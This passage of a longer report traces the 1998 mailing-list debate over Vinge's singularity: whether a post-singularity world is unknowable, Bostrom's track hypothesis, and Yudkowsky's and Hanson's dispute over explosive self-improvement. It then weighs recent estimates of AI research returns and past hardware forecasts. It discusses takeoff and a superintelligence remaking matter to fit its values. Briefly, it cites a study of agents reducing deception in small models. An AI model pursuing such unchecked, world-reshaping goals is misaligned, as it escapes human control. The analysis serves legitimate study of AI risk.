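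Sullivan first wrote his comment for the list as a reply to Yudkowsky, who believed that superhuman minds might work out why anything exists. Vinge mostly agreed with Sullivan and did not expect superhumans to discover first causes or compute with infinite numbers, though he no longer ruled these out completely. So people can infer some of a superhuman mind's limits from Sullivan's argument, but very little about what it will do within them.

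Hal Finney accepted the comparison with lower animals but drew the opposite conclusion. In a message to the list, he pointed out that insects probably understand nothing at all, so their failure to understand people proves little about creatures that can understand things (Finney, 1998). For a fairer comparison, he considered the working model of their surroundings that evolution has given insects, which they use to find food and avoid danger. He asked whether that model also works on people, at the level of detail that insects need.

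He thought it works quite well. A butterfly treats a person like any other large animal and flies away, which is sensible because some people try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off humans very successfully. People might likewise draw a few simple, correct conclusions about posthumans without being able to imagine their mental lives.

Of these replies, Finney's assumes the least, because it works even if human minds are nothing special. But it is less reassuring than he suggested. Instinct helps a butterfly avoid a net, but the butterfly can't tell that a farmer is about to plow the meadow. Such instincts also evolved over a very long time, as insects that reacted wrongly died, and people would have no such period of trial and error with superhuman minds. Finney shows that people could still make some predictions, which refutes the "completely unknowable" claim,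 but these may not be the predictions they need most.

### What no mind could do

The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean unpredictable and asked what that would require. A few events, such as tomorrow's sunrise, are nearly certain, but most useful predictions only say that some outcomes are more likely than others. Nobody could be sure who would win the American presidential election of 1996, but Bill Clinton was much more likely to win than Bob Dole, given the information available beforehand. For a future to be completely unpredictable, a forecaster would have to consider every possibility equally likely. This is hard to state consistently, because if one of several equally likely outcomes is split into two, the outcomes on the new list are no longer all equally likely.

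Nielsen thought people could at least rule some things out. Special relativity implies that anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, and physicists have good reason to think both are impossible. In 1982 two groups of physicists used elementary facts about quantum mechanics, known since the 1920s, to prove that no device can copy unknown quantum states. People can therefore discover new limits on future machines without new physics and without knowing how the machines will work.

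He gave another example from computer science, called Succinct Circuit Value. The problem is to work out the output of a circuit, which is a network of simple logical operations, from a description that may be far shorter than the circuit itself. If each operation has a label 100 bits long, the circuit can contain about 10^30 operations. A machine that performed a billion billion of them per second would need about 40,000 years to go through them all, and adding ten bits to the labels would multiply the time by about a thousand. Some of these circuits have shortcuts, but computer scientists have proved that no method is fast in every case, and that limit would also apply to a superhuman mind.

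These results concern only limits. Nielsen was not sure that people could say much about politics or economics after superhuman AI, since they already forecast both badly. Broderick wondered whether anything except game theory and the laws of physics would still offer guidance, while Yudkowsky doubted that even game theory and everyday physics would still apply.

Vinge accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody could attain. This contradicted a claim he recalled making somewhere, or giving to a character, that after the singularity people could attain any goal they could state and objectively measure.

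### Bostrom's case for steering

Bostrom thought that people had not noticed how much the unpredictability claim asserts. It goes beyond saying that people know little about the world after the singularity, and says that they cannot know more. He drew out a practical consequence, which comes to this:

1. People who want the singularity to go well must choose between present actions according to their effects on the world afterwards.
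2. To do that, they need some way of anticipating those effects.
3. If nobody can know anything about that world, nobody can anticipate them.
4. In that case, nobody has any reason to try to steer the singularity toward a good outcome.

This is a problem for anyone who believes both that the future is unknowable and that people should try to influence it. It does not prove that the future is predictable, since people might really be in the hopeless position that the last step describes. Vinge held both beliefs. He had written about setting the initial conditions of an avalanche, and had recommended intelligence amplification partly because it gave people more options. To be consistent, he needed at least Nielsen's unequal probabilities, and these would be enough. If one route to superhuman intelligence has a 60 percent chance of leaving people alive and another has a 40 percent chance, someone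 who knows nothing else still has a good reason to choose the first.

Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" stopped intelligent people from thinking past a certain point, and that Vinge's fans regularly scolded those who tried. He asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. Vinge did not, but he said that he liked to speculate about superhumans and that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" in a soft takeoff.

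Bostrom thought economic reasoning could be used to predict some of the behavior of competing superintelligences. He also expected a superintelligence to colonize space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Such a civilization would be hard to overlook, which he gave as a reason to reject Vinge's theory that aliens are too weird to interact with. By 1998 Vinge himself had become less convinced by the theory and thought self-destruction better explained why we haven't heard from aliens.

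Mitchell Porter made fun of these confident claims near the end of the open discussion. He claimed to have found out what would happen at the singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. His mock findings were that a superintelligence would be fundamentally incomprehensible to humans and would not expand in all directions at nearly the speed of light.

Bostrom's most ambitious proposal was the "track hypothesis", the idea that the future can be predicted from the values of the first superintelligence. He argued that people will either create that superintelligence or become it, so they should be able to influence what it values. He thought it would keep its basic values, and that the tendency to rebel and choose a worthier purpose, which many people expect of any sufficiently intelligent being, was at most a fact about human psychology. The superintelligence could then use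 its advanced technology to make the world fit its values. So to predict the outcome, people need to work out what the creators of the first superintelligence will value.

He suspected that only a few values were plausible candidates. Each value defines what he called an attractor, the state of the world that contains the most of whatever that value favors. If the value were pleasure, the superintelligence would gradually rearrange all the matter it could reach into structures that produce the most pleasure. Once the world began moving toward such a state, it would not change direction.

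Bostrom argued that a mind's intelligence has little to do with its goals. As an example, he imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. He saw "nothing implausible" about such a mind, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build one.

The bench example makes the first half of the hypothesis persuasive. Someone who knew that a superintelligence's only goal was to make benches could predict a universe full of benches without understanding any of its engineering. The animal comparisons are a weak objection to this kind of prediction, because it doesn't depend on understanding how the machine would reach its goal.

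The second half, which infers the machine's values from its creators, is much shakier. If a mind can have a purpose that nobody would choose, as in the example of the benches, it could also acquire one by accident, and then its creators' wishes would be a poor guide to what happens. Bostrom allowed for unintended values but wrote that they would require "a serious mistake". How much the hypothesis predicts depends on how often people make such mistakes, and he gave no estimate. The hypothesis also needs one set of values to prevail. If rival superintelligences had to compromise, or if minds merged and divided as Vinge imagined, the result might match nobody's original values.

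Bostrom granted that people might know the future's governing value and still be unable to picture that future. Someone might know that a superintelligence was maximizing pleasure but be unable to calculate what physical structure that required, and they would certainly be unable to imagine the bliss. He agreed that posthumans might in this sense be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish, but he thought people could still make useful predictions about much of how posthumans would behave.

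### What Vinge kept

Vinge said in his replies that "qualitatively less understandable" was the mild form of his claim and was still very credible. Hanson had accepted this wording, and he concluded in his list post *Singularity* that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", "though he for some reason still likes to use that word". Hanson also granted that advanced technologies might allow styles of thought radically different from human ones.

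The mild claim is easier to defend but harder to test, because many people already find technology baffling and nobody has a way to tell when that has become a different kind of bafflement.

Vinge soon dropped the mild form. On September 19 he told the list that the coming change would very likely be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, adding "(or a goldfish :-)". After he retired from teaching, he told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in an interview that the world after the singularity was "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side" of it. *The Singularity and Schools* (Danaylov, 2012) quotes him as still standing by his 1993 essay and calling the singularity "vast and unknowable change". His softer wording in 1998 looks more like a concession to good critics than a lasting change of mind.

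Vinge later qualified his view. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) includes a 2008 interview in which he recalled meeting Moravec at an AI conference in 1982. Moravec agreed with everything he said except the word "singularity", because the change would seem smooth to anyone who took part in it. "I intend to ride that curve", Moravec told him, and he expected to see quite clearly what was going on. Vinge still thought that minds smarter than people were beyond human understanding, but he conceded that this might be "a moot point" if people became smarter along the way. They could do that only if the transition took years, and in the version that frightened him most it took about a hundred hours.

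## Would progress become sudden once machines improved machines?

The takeoff that frightened Vinge most would last about a hundred hours and would require machines to improve one another extremely quickly. Good asserted in 1965 that they would, and Yudkowsky's 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity" offered a calculation to support this claim. On September 18, 1998, near the end of the open discussion of Vinge's idea, Hanson told the list that the essay was the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth.

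### Infinitely many doublings in four years

Yudkowsky started from the trend of computers doubling in speed every two years while human engineers did the work. Suppose that computers as capable as those engineers take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years, as before. But they now run twice as fast, so they fit the next two years of thinking into one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three, and so on:

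2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If t is the number of years since the start, the machines' speed at each doubling lies on the curve 4/(4 − t), which has the same shape as 1/(T − x) in the mathematical metaphor. Most of the change comes at the very end. After ten doublings the machines are about a thousand times as fast as at the start, with a day and a half left, and after twenty they are about a million times as fast, with two minutes left.

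The example was older than Yudkowsky's essay. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, credits the same model to a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Moravec later showed that the speed need not double each time. If the second generation of machines is 4 times as fast as the first, the third 9 times and the fourth 16 times, the total time for all the generations is still finite. If they are only 2, 3 and 4 times as fast, the total time grows without limit, so speed does not become infinite in a finite time.

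All these versions assume that every step takes the same amount of thinking. Suppose instead that each doubling needs d times as much thinking as the last. (This extension is this report's, not Yudkowsky's.) The work grows by a factor of d while the machines' speed doubles, so each doubling takes d/2 times as long as the one before. If d is below 2, all the doublings together take 4/(2 − d) years.

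| d | Length of the first four doublings, in years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Infinite speed after 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | Infinite speed after 8 years |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.81, 1.71 | Infinite speed after 40 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Ordinary exponential growth |
| 2.5 | 2, 2.5, 3.13, 3.91 | Slower and slower doublings |

A skeptic therefore has to show that the difficulty of research grows faster than the machines' ability to deal with it. If research gets 50 percent harder with every doubling, the process still runs away, only later.

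### Hanson's objections

Hanson asked whose thinking the model counted. If it counted everybody's, hardware should have improved faster as the population grew, but the population had tripled since 1930 and doubling times had not shrunk to match. If it counted only that of hardware researchers, doubling times should have fallen as the industry hired more of them. He didn't believe they had, and asked whether anyone on the list had figures. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the time to the next doubling.

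These points are good evidence that d is above 1, but not that it is above 2. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chip makers needed twenty times as many engineers to keep up the same pace over twenty doublings. Each doubling would have taken about 16 percent more work than the last, which makes d about 1.16. For d to be 2, the workforce would have had to grow a millionfold. But a count of engineers is only a rough guide. It leaves out the industry's growing spending on factories and equipment, so d may be higher. Engineers also duplicate one another's work, so the useful thinking grew by less than their number, and d may be lower.

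In the exchange with Vinge, Hanson argued more broadly that improvement gets harder as it proceeds, because people usually make the easiest improvements first. Some people, he wrote, picture an engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1 percent smarter, and they assume that each step is equally hard. Students do learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable things early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the century, but steadily. Computers had been making engineers "smarter" for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the design tasks got harder as the engineers got better.

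He also distinguished a one-time gain from faster growth. If an economy grows by 3 percent a year and cleverer workers suddenly raise its output from 100 units to 120, it stays 20 percent larger than it would have been, but it still grows by 3 percent a year. Hanson accepted that larger economies may grow somewhat faster, but that had been true for thousands of years, so it was no reason to expect anything beyond the acceleration already visible in history.

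This argument works well against the view that a clever machine is one more useful invention. It works less well against Yudkowsky's loop, where each gain goes straight into the research that produces the next. Damien Sullivan pointed out that such a loop was already running, since engineers used each chip to design its successor and probably couldn't have managed without it. He expected exponential progress and saw no reason for it to be explosive. But an engineer with a faster computer still thinks at the old speed. The four-year sum applies only if the machines do practically all of the thinking, and in 1998 they did very little of it.

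Vinge based his own expectation of rapid progress on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tries out solutions on living creatures, which is slow. People can try them out in their heads, often thousands of times faster, and computers would run such simulations faster still. In the list post *Singularity*, Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that growth had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran no faster, and that processors had become vastly faster over the past century with little effect on growth.

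Hal Finney replied that there might not yet be enough computing power to matter, but that in a few decades computers would have more of it than all human brains combined. Hanson answered that if computing then determined the rate of growth, the economy might double every two years, though he wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge. Doubling every two years means growth of about 41 percent a year, far above normal rates.

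### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied the same day, saying that Hanson had mistaken an illustration of feedback for a technical argument. He agreed that the scenario was implausible as it stood, because nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever or that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as people. He had meant to show that past human progress is a poor guide once the researchers think faster. He argued that most people would accept that the world might become unrecognizable in a million years, and that a fast enough machine could do a million years of thinking in a much shorter time.

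He called the scenario a "least-case argument" because it counted only speed and left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and, above all, improvements in the quality of thought. Someone who spots a better approach may save more time than someone who works through a bad one twice as fast.

But the scenario also left out things that would slow the loop. Later problems may be harder, and building chips and running experiments take time. Because the example omits factors that would speed up the loop as well as factors that would slow it, it doesn't set a lower bound on how fast progress would be. If d were 2.5, better thinking might or might not bring it below 2, and nobody in 1998 had a way to measure it.

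Readers continued to take the essay's numbers literally. In August 2001 a subscriber calculated from them that the curve would go vertical in March 2004. Yudkowsky replied that the scenario "was a metaphor, not a projection" and could begin only after human-equivalent AI researchers existed. He expected it to take a couple of weeks from then instead of a couple of years, because such an AI could rewrite its software and take over more hardware. In 1998 he had estimated that the singularity would follow an AI with superhuman scientific ability by anywhere from an hour to a year.

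### Hanson's own route to explosive growth

Hanson did not rule out very fast growth, and that June he had published a model of it in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), which treated growth as a matter of supply and demand for investment. In this model, technology determines how many worthwhile projects there are, and human nature determines how much people will save for a given return. He estimated that people discount the future by about 3 percent a year and want an extra percentage point of return for every point of expected growth in their consumption. In 1995 consumption per person was growing by about 2 percent a year, so investors would have wanted a return of about 5 percent.

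The economy in this model has two modes. In the slow mode, human impatience largely sets the return on investment, and better technology mainly leads people to save more. As people approach saving all their income, the return begins to depend on technology, and growth can accelerate sharply.

Hanson tracked this through a savings fraction, the share of capital that goes into making more capital, adjusted for how much of the return investors keep. It was 34 percent in 1825, 50 percent in 1905 and 68 percent in 1995. He also gave 13 percent for 1750, from very crude data. Rising at roughly 20 points per century, the fraction would approach 100 percent around 2150. Growth would speed up most near the end of that rise. At the 1995 rate of population growth, his equations for returns and savings imply that consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year at a savings fraction of 68 percent, by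 13 percent at 90 percent, and by 157 percent at 99 percent.

A single technology could bring the fast mode forward only by raising the return on the worst project that investors still think worth funding. High returns on a few projects wouldn't be enough, because investors race to start each project as soon as it looks barely profitable, which uses up the extra return. The technology would therefore have to improve nearly every kind of capital, since any kind it didn't improve would become a bottleneck. Hanson gave the example of electricity. If generating it cost almost nothing, the economy would hardly change at first, because delivery makes up most of the price.

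Hanson's test is demanding, but a machine that can do any job is one of the few inventions that could plausibly pass it. His model also assumes that investors have preferences shaped by human evolution, and machines that own capital might be far more patient. In another paper from the same year, he modeled computers replacing skilled workers and found that the world economy could double within months. By then, he and Yudkowsky disagreed less about whether growth could become extremely fast than about whether one machine could cause it alone, by thinking.

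### A surge instead

In his comment, Max More questioned two assumptions. The first was that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically from human-level AI. He noted that people already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists haven't learned how to raise it. He saw no reason why machines should do better without fundamentally better ideas. A single AI might think much faster than one person, but people can already divide a research problem among a large community, and a fast AI would still have to wait for the results of its experiments. He thought the step to superintelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

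The second assumption, which More disputed, was that everything would change within weeks of the first superintelligence. He thought a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of others, so it would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organizations. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganize their work. He therefore expected a "Surge, not a Singularity".

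His argument about cognitive scientists is the weaker of the two, because they can't edit a human brain, test the result overnight and copy it if it works, as programmers can with software. The argument about organizations is stronger, although it applies more to hospitals and factories than to a program that reaches all its users in a day.

Anders Sandberg approached the same problem by looking at how technology spreads. If advances build on one another faster than they spread, whoever is ahead pulls further ahead, and one small group might dominate everyone else. He thought this unlikely because new technologies seemed to be spreading faster as the century went on. In the 1980s Swedes had called the cell phone *yuppie-nalle*, "yuppie's teddy bear", but by 1998 a sizable share of the country had one. A small group would also lack specialists in most of the fields it needed. Sandberg guessed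 that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely was somewhere in size between a small nation and the whole world economy. That estimate assumes human specialists, but an AI that could copy itself might supply its own.

Alexander Chislenko distrusted extrapolation from growth curves. He wrote that at every point in history, people pay most attention to whatever trend is about to peak. They had extrapolated population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and each had slowed down. Now they were extrapolating computer memory and speed. He remembered working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. He also doubted that better hardware would be enough. If programmers could model the intelligence of a small insect in 1998, a millionfold increase in memory and speed would give them "a lot of very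 fast insects".

Vinge agreed about the habit but thought computing deserved to be singled out for an independent reason, because computing power, unlike energy use, could plausibly lead to superhuman intelligence. That is a fair reply to the charge of following fashion, but not to the remark about insects, which is close to Vinge's own point about the fast dog.

He hoped for a soft takeoff, but when he ranked the possibilities for the mailing list by likelihood, he put it third, behind a "very hard takeoff" and no singularity at all. The two routes to a soft takeoff were intelligence amplification and "Metaman", in which people and their machines gradually merge into a worldwide organism.

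### The debate of 2008

Hanson had also argued on the list in 1998 that AI seemed to advance through many little insights, which took researchers years of reading and experience to accumulate. Yudkowsky expected a few big insights. John Clark, another subscriber, asked what would happen if machines discovered even small insights at an astronomical rate. Hanson replied that he would first need to hear why machines should be able to do that.

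Ten years later, Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the disagreement in dozens of blog posts, which Yudkowsky's institute later published as a book. They called a hard takeoff "foom". Yudkowsky thought one AI project might improve its own system so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson expected many projects to copy, buy and sell one another's advances, so growth might be very fast but no single project would leave the others behind.

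Yudkowsky no longer relied on the arithmetic of 1996, and on his website he now describes all his material from 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete". In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, one of his posts in the debate, he first imagined that Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998. He thought it would be badly wrong to expect Moore's law to drop back to its 1998 level. He then imagined that somebody gave the engineers sealed computers from 2018 containing no knowledge from that year. He thought it would be just as wrong to expect a tenfold speedup, with a doubling every 1.8 months.

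Yudkowsky's Intel example comes close to conceding Hanson's objection that better-equipped engineers had not sped up Moore's law, but he used it to show why the chip industry was a poor guide to AI. Intel's chips improve its engineers' computers but not their brains, so the most important input to the research stays the same, whereas a self-improving AI would be both the researcher and the product.

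Hanson's forecasts were also bold. Econlib (2008) quotes an article he wrote that year on the economics of the singularity, which compared a possible new era of growth with the earlier transitions to farming and industry. If it followed the same pattern, growth would speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, and an economy that doubled every fifteen years would double in "somewhere from a week to a month". (Dividing fifteen years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months.) He still thought that innovators use up the easy ideas, while a larger economy lets people explore more of them.

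In *New report*, a 2013 post announcing a long paper on the subject, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment". This is how much extra thinking a system gains by using its thinking to improve itself. Hanson's complaint about easy gains was also about returns, so by then the two men at least agreed on what should be measured.

### What researchers have measured

Recent work mostly concerns software, because developers can use an improved program in their research almost at once, whereas new chips have to be manufactured. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that ordinary improvements could start a runaway process if they fed back into the research, without any sudden jump in ability. The case for fast takeoff therefore no longer depends on the few big insights that Yudkowsky expected in 1998.

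The central quantity is the return to research effort, r, which is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if AI did all the research, progress would fade with r below 1, continue at the same rate with r at exactly 1, and accelerate for as long as r stayed above 1. They cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill, based on historical data from three subfields of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

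This supports Yudkowsky's side and is the closest thing yet to an answer to his 1996 example. An r of 1 corresponds to a d of 2, and an r of 1.2 to 1.9 corresponds to a d of about 1.8 to 1.4. Research does get harder, as Hanson said, but on these figures too slowly to stop a runaway. But Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited and the models stylized, and that the estimates may be too high.

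The high and low estimates of r also imply very different accelerations. Using the same conversion, if r is 1.9, the pace becomes ten times as fast after about seven doublings, when software is about 130 times as efficient. If r is 1.2, that takes about twenty doublings, which make software a million times as efficient. If software can become only a thousand times as efficient before it reaches some limit, the pace still becomes ten times as fast under the high estimate, but only about three times as fast under the low one.

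Hanson's bottlenecks are still in dispute too. The evidence that Chan and colleagues review looks like this:

| Possible bottleneck | Evidence | Which side it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for experiments | If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, software gains alone probably can't cause an explosion. Nobody has shown whether they must. | Neither yet |
| Data | The supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even today's pace after 2028. In math and coding, models can learn from their own checked attempts. | Yudkowsky's in AI research, Hanson's in fields such as biology |
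| Tasks that resist automation | In one economic model, fast enough automation overcomes them. There are no data on which tasks they will be. | Yudkowsky's, weakly |
| Waiting time | A training run can take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid the wait by improving an existing model. | Hanson's, though nobody has measured the effect directly |

Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. This fast rise undermines More's doubt that machines would make much headway on the problem. But the share of work AI does isn't a measure of how much faster research goes. If AI did that 26 percent instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 percent it would go ten times as fast, so automating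 the last tasks would speed up research more than automating the first ones.

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, concluded in September 2026 that productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion, but were probably approaching it. The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicted fully automated coding three to five years later than before, largely because the group expected less help from AI before that point. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* sharply shortened the forecasts. The main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research.

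Ord's paper is mainly about the shape of the growth curve, and it counts against the literal infinity in the 1996 example. He calls the time needed for one round of the loop the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, so the curve never becomes vertical, however large each improvement is. Suppose that no doubling in Yudkowsky's example can take less than three months, about the length of a long training run. The machines still reach sixteen times their starting speed after three years and nine months. From then on they get sixteen times faster every year, which is exponential growth. If the improvements kept getting bigger, growth could be faster than exponential and still never reach infinity. Ord thinks this kind of explosion is more likely.

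None of this supports a takeoff of a hundred hours. A tenfold acceleration over a year and a half would be a soft takeoff by the standard of Vinge's arms race, but it would be fast for a legislature, which might take that long to pass one law. It would also take much less time than the years or decades that More allowed for the step to superintelligence.

Ord also notes that most of these models track efficiency, meaning how much AI labor a given amount of computing can supply. They describe an explosion in the quantity of research, and he considers them a lower bound because an AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. There is no agreed way to measure such gains in intelligence. Yudkowsky had expressed the same reservation about his own example in 1998.

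## When did early writers expect it, and how have their dates held up?

The early writers gave many dates for the start of a takeoff, but they were predicting different events. Good and Vinge estimated when the first intelligence greater than a human's would appear. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, and Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, mostly estimated when hardware would be powerful enough to match the brain. Bostrom (1997) gave the same figures in an earlier version of his paper. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, set a deadline for his own project.

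| Writer | Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | 1978 | Machines that can design better machines | A guess |
| Good, 1965 | Probably before 2001 | An ultraintelligent machine | Opinion |
| Moravec, as Vinge cited him in 1993 | In 10 to 40 years | Computers as powerful as a brain | Brain estimate and hardware trend |
| Vinge, 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Intelligence greater than human | Largely the hardware trend |
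| Bostrom, 1997 | 2004 to 2024 | Computers as powerful as a brain | Brain estimate and hardware trend |
| Bostrom, 1997 | By about 2033 | Superhuman AI | Hardware, plus a guess about neuroscience |
| Broderick, 1998 | About 2050, perhaps 2020 | The "Spike", which blocks confident forecasts | The opinions of unnamed scientists |
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | 2010, preferably 2005 | Intelligence greater than human | A target |

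Vinge gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and in his 2003 annotations he still thought the range reasonable. Bostrom explained in a 2008 postscript that he had outlined only "the case for" superhuman AI by 2033, and that he gave it less than a 50 percent chance.

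In September 1999, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that without him in charge, AI researchers would need until 2020 "to think their way out of a cardboard box". He wanted to finish by 2005. The version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" that the blogger Papworth quoted gives a more conventional estimate, that computers will match the brain's raw power in 2021.

### Comparing a brain with a computer

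That estimate, like Bostrom's, came from Moravec's method of extending the trend in computer power to the year when it would match the brain's estimated power.

Moravec began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching the whole brain takes about 10^14 instructions per second.

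Bostrom used this as his lower figure. For the upper one, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, then rounded the result, 2.5 × 10^17, down to 10^17. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, about six doublings short of the lower figure and seventeen short of the upper one. If speed doubled every twelve to eighteen months, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024.

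Moravec thought chess supported his estimate. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about one-thirtieth of the computing power he attributed to a brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov used his brain on chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But Moravec had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. If he had put the brain at 10^15, he could have explained the match equally well by saying the efficiency was one three-hundredth.

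A tenfold error moves the date by 3.3 doublings, or five years at eighteen months per doubling. The next table starts from the same 1997 supercomputer. The last estimate comes from Blue Brain, a Swiss project to simulate brain tissue in fine detail, which Bostrom described in a 2005 postscript.

| Brain estimate, in operations per second | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
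|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (Moravec's figure in the 1980s) | 2000 | 2002 | 2003 |
| 10^14 (Moravec's figure in the 1990s) | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 (Bostrom's upper figure, unrounded) | 2015 | 2024 | 2032 |
| 2 × 10^19 (Blue Brain) | 2021 | 2033 | 2045 |

Small choices can produce such errors. Moravec (2004) explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he raised his figure from 10^13 to 10^14 by scaling up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. Broderick's *Excerpts from The Spike* linked Vinge's range to the optimists, who thought a machine a hundred or a thousand times better than existing hardware would be enough. Others believed that the brain does its computing inside its cells, which would put the date much later.

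The predicted date also depends on the type of computer. In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough power before 2010, but a $1,000 personal computer to have it only by 2030.

### The hardware came first

The hardware forecasts were fairly accurate. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed Bostrom's lower figure on schedule, reaching 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second by October 2005. Japan's Fugaku passed the upper one in 2020, according to the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. Moravec's cheap machines also arrived roughly on time. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card released in 2022, performs about 83 trillion standard operations per second, and more at the lower precision that neural networks can use.

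Moravec's earlier dates had been much too soon. In 1974 he put the brain at 10^12 operations per second and thought that an effort like the Apollo moon program could wire together enough microchips in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he could see that nobody would pay for this, so he allowed twenty years and a budget like a weapons laboratory's. In the mid-1980s he gave up on that too and decided to wait for cheap computers, which meant 2020 or 2030. His estimate for the brain had risen only tenfold. In 1974 he had assumed that transistor costs fell a hundredfold per decade, and at that rate the higher estimate explains five years of the roughly forty-year delay. Most of the rest came from no longer counting on a large budget.

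Human-level AI did not arrive with Blue Gene/L in 2005. Vinge had warned in 1993 that the software would probably take many false starts, so self-aware machines would need hardware well beyond the brain's. Bostrom expected neuroscientists to supply the missing principles by about 2012, which he called "a wild guess". He was right about the computers and about imitating the brain in a general way. But he doubted that backpropagation, which trains neural networks by adjusting each connection to reduce the error, would work for large networks, because "it doesn't scale well". Developers now use it to train networks with hundreds of billions of adjustable connections.

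The brain comparison also left out the computation needed for learning. At 10^14 operations per second, a brain performs about 10^23 operations in thirty years. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, roughly two hundred times as many. Moravec expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own and then copy the results into every robot, but he did not foresee how this would affect his dates.

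In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote a much more elaborate report for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, that did estimate the computing needed for training. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, she gave "transformative AI" a 10 percent chance by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in an essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He published it in December 2021, and he had once calculated that computers would match brains that year. His first example was Moravec, who he said had predicted strong AI by 2010. That was unfair, since Moravec's relevant heading in *Mind Children* gave forty years, or 2028, for human equivalence.

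### Signs that it was coming

In 1993 Vinge also described the signs he expected to see as the singularity approached. Machines would take over higher and higher levels of work, until only a shrinking elite did anything truly productive, and radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. In his 1998 replies, he added that the best research groups would no longer be badly short of scientists and engineers.

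The evidence from high-level work is strong. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that in October 2026 its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and that a computer-checked version of the proof was ready the next day. In November researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Both results go well beyond the routine tasks suggested by Vinge's phrase "low-level drudgery". The order in which he expected work to be automated was also partly wrong, because AI reached research mathematics before it reached most manual trades.

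AI is also doing more of the research on AI. One example is the rising share of supervised work at Anthropic. Another is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), in which Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents try to reduce ten measurable faults, such as deception, in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. That is close to Vinge's sign about research groups, at least for problems where results can be clearly scored.

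Ideas are also becoming commonplace faster. Vinge estimated in 1993 that a new idea took about eighteen months to spread, down from decades. In a blog post of November 25, 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed an AI-assisted paper on quantum proofs that would have been a top result of 2025, but that he had almost forgotten days after it appeared.

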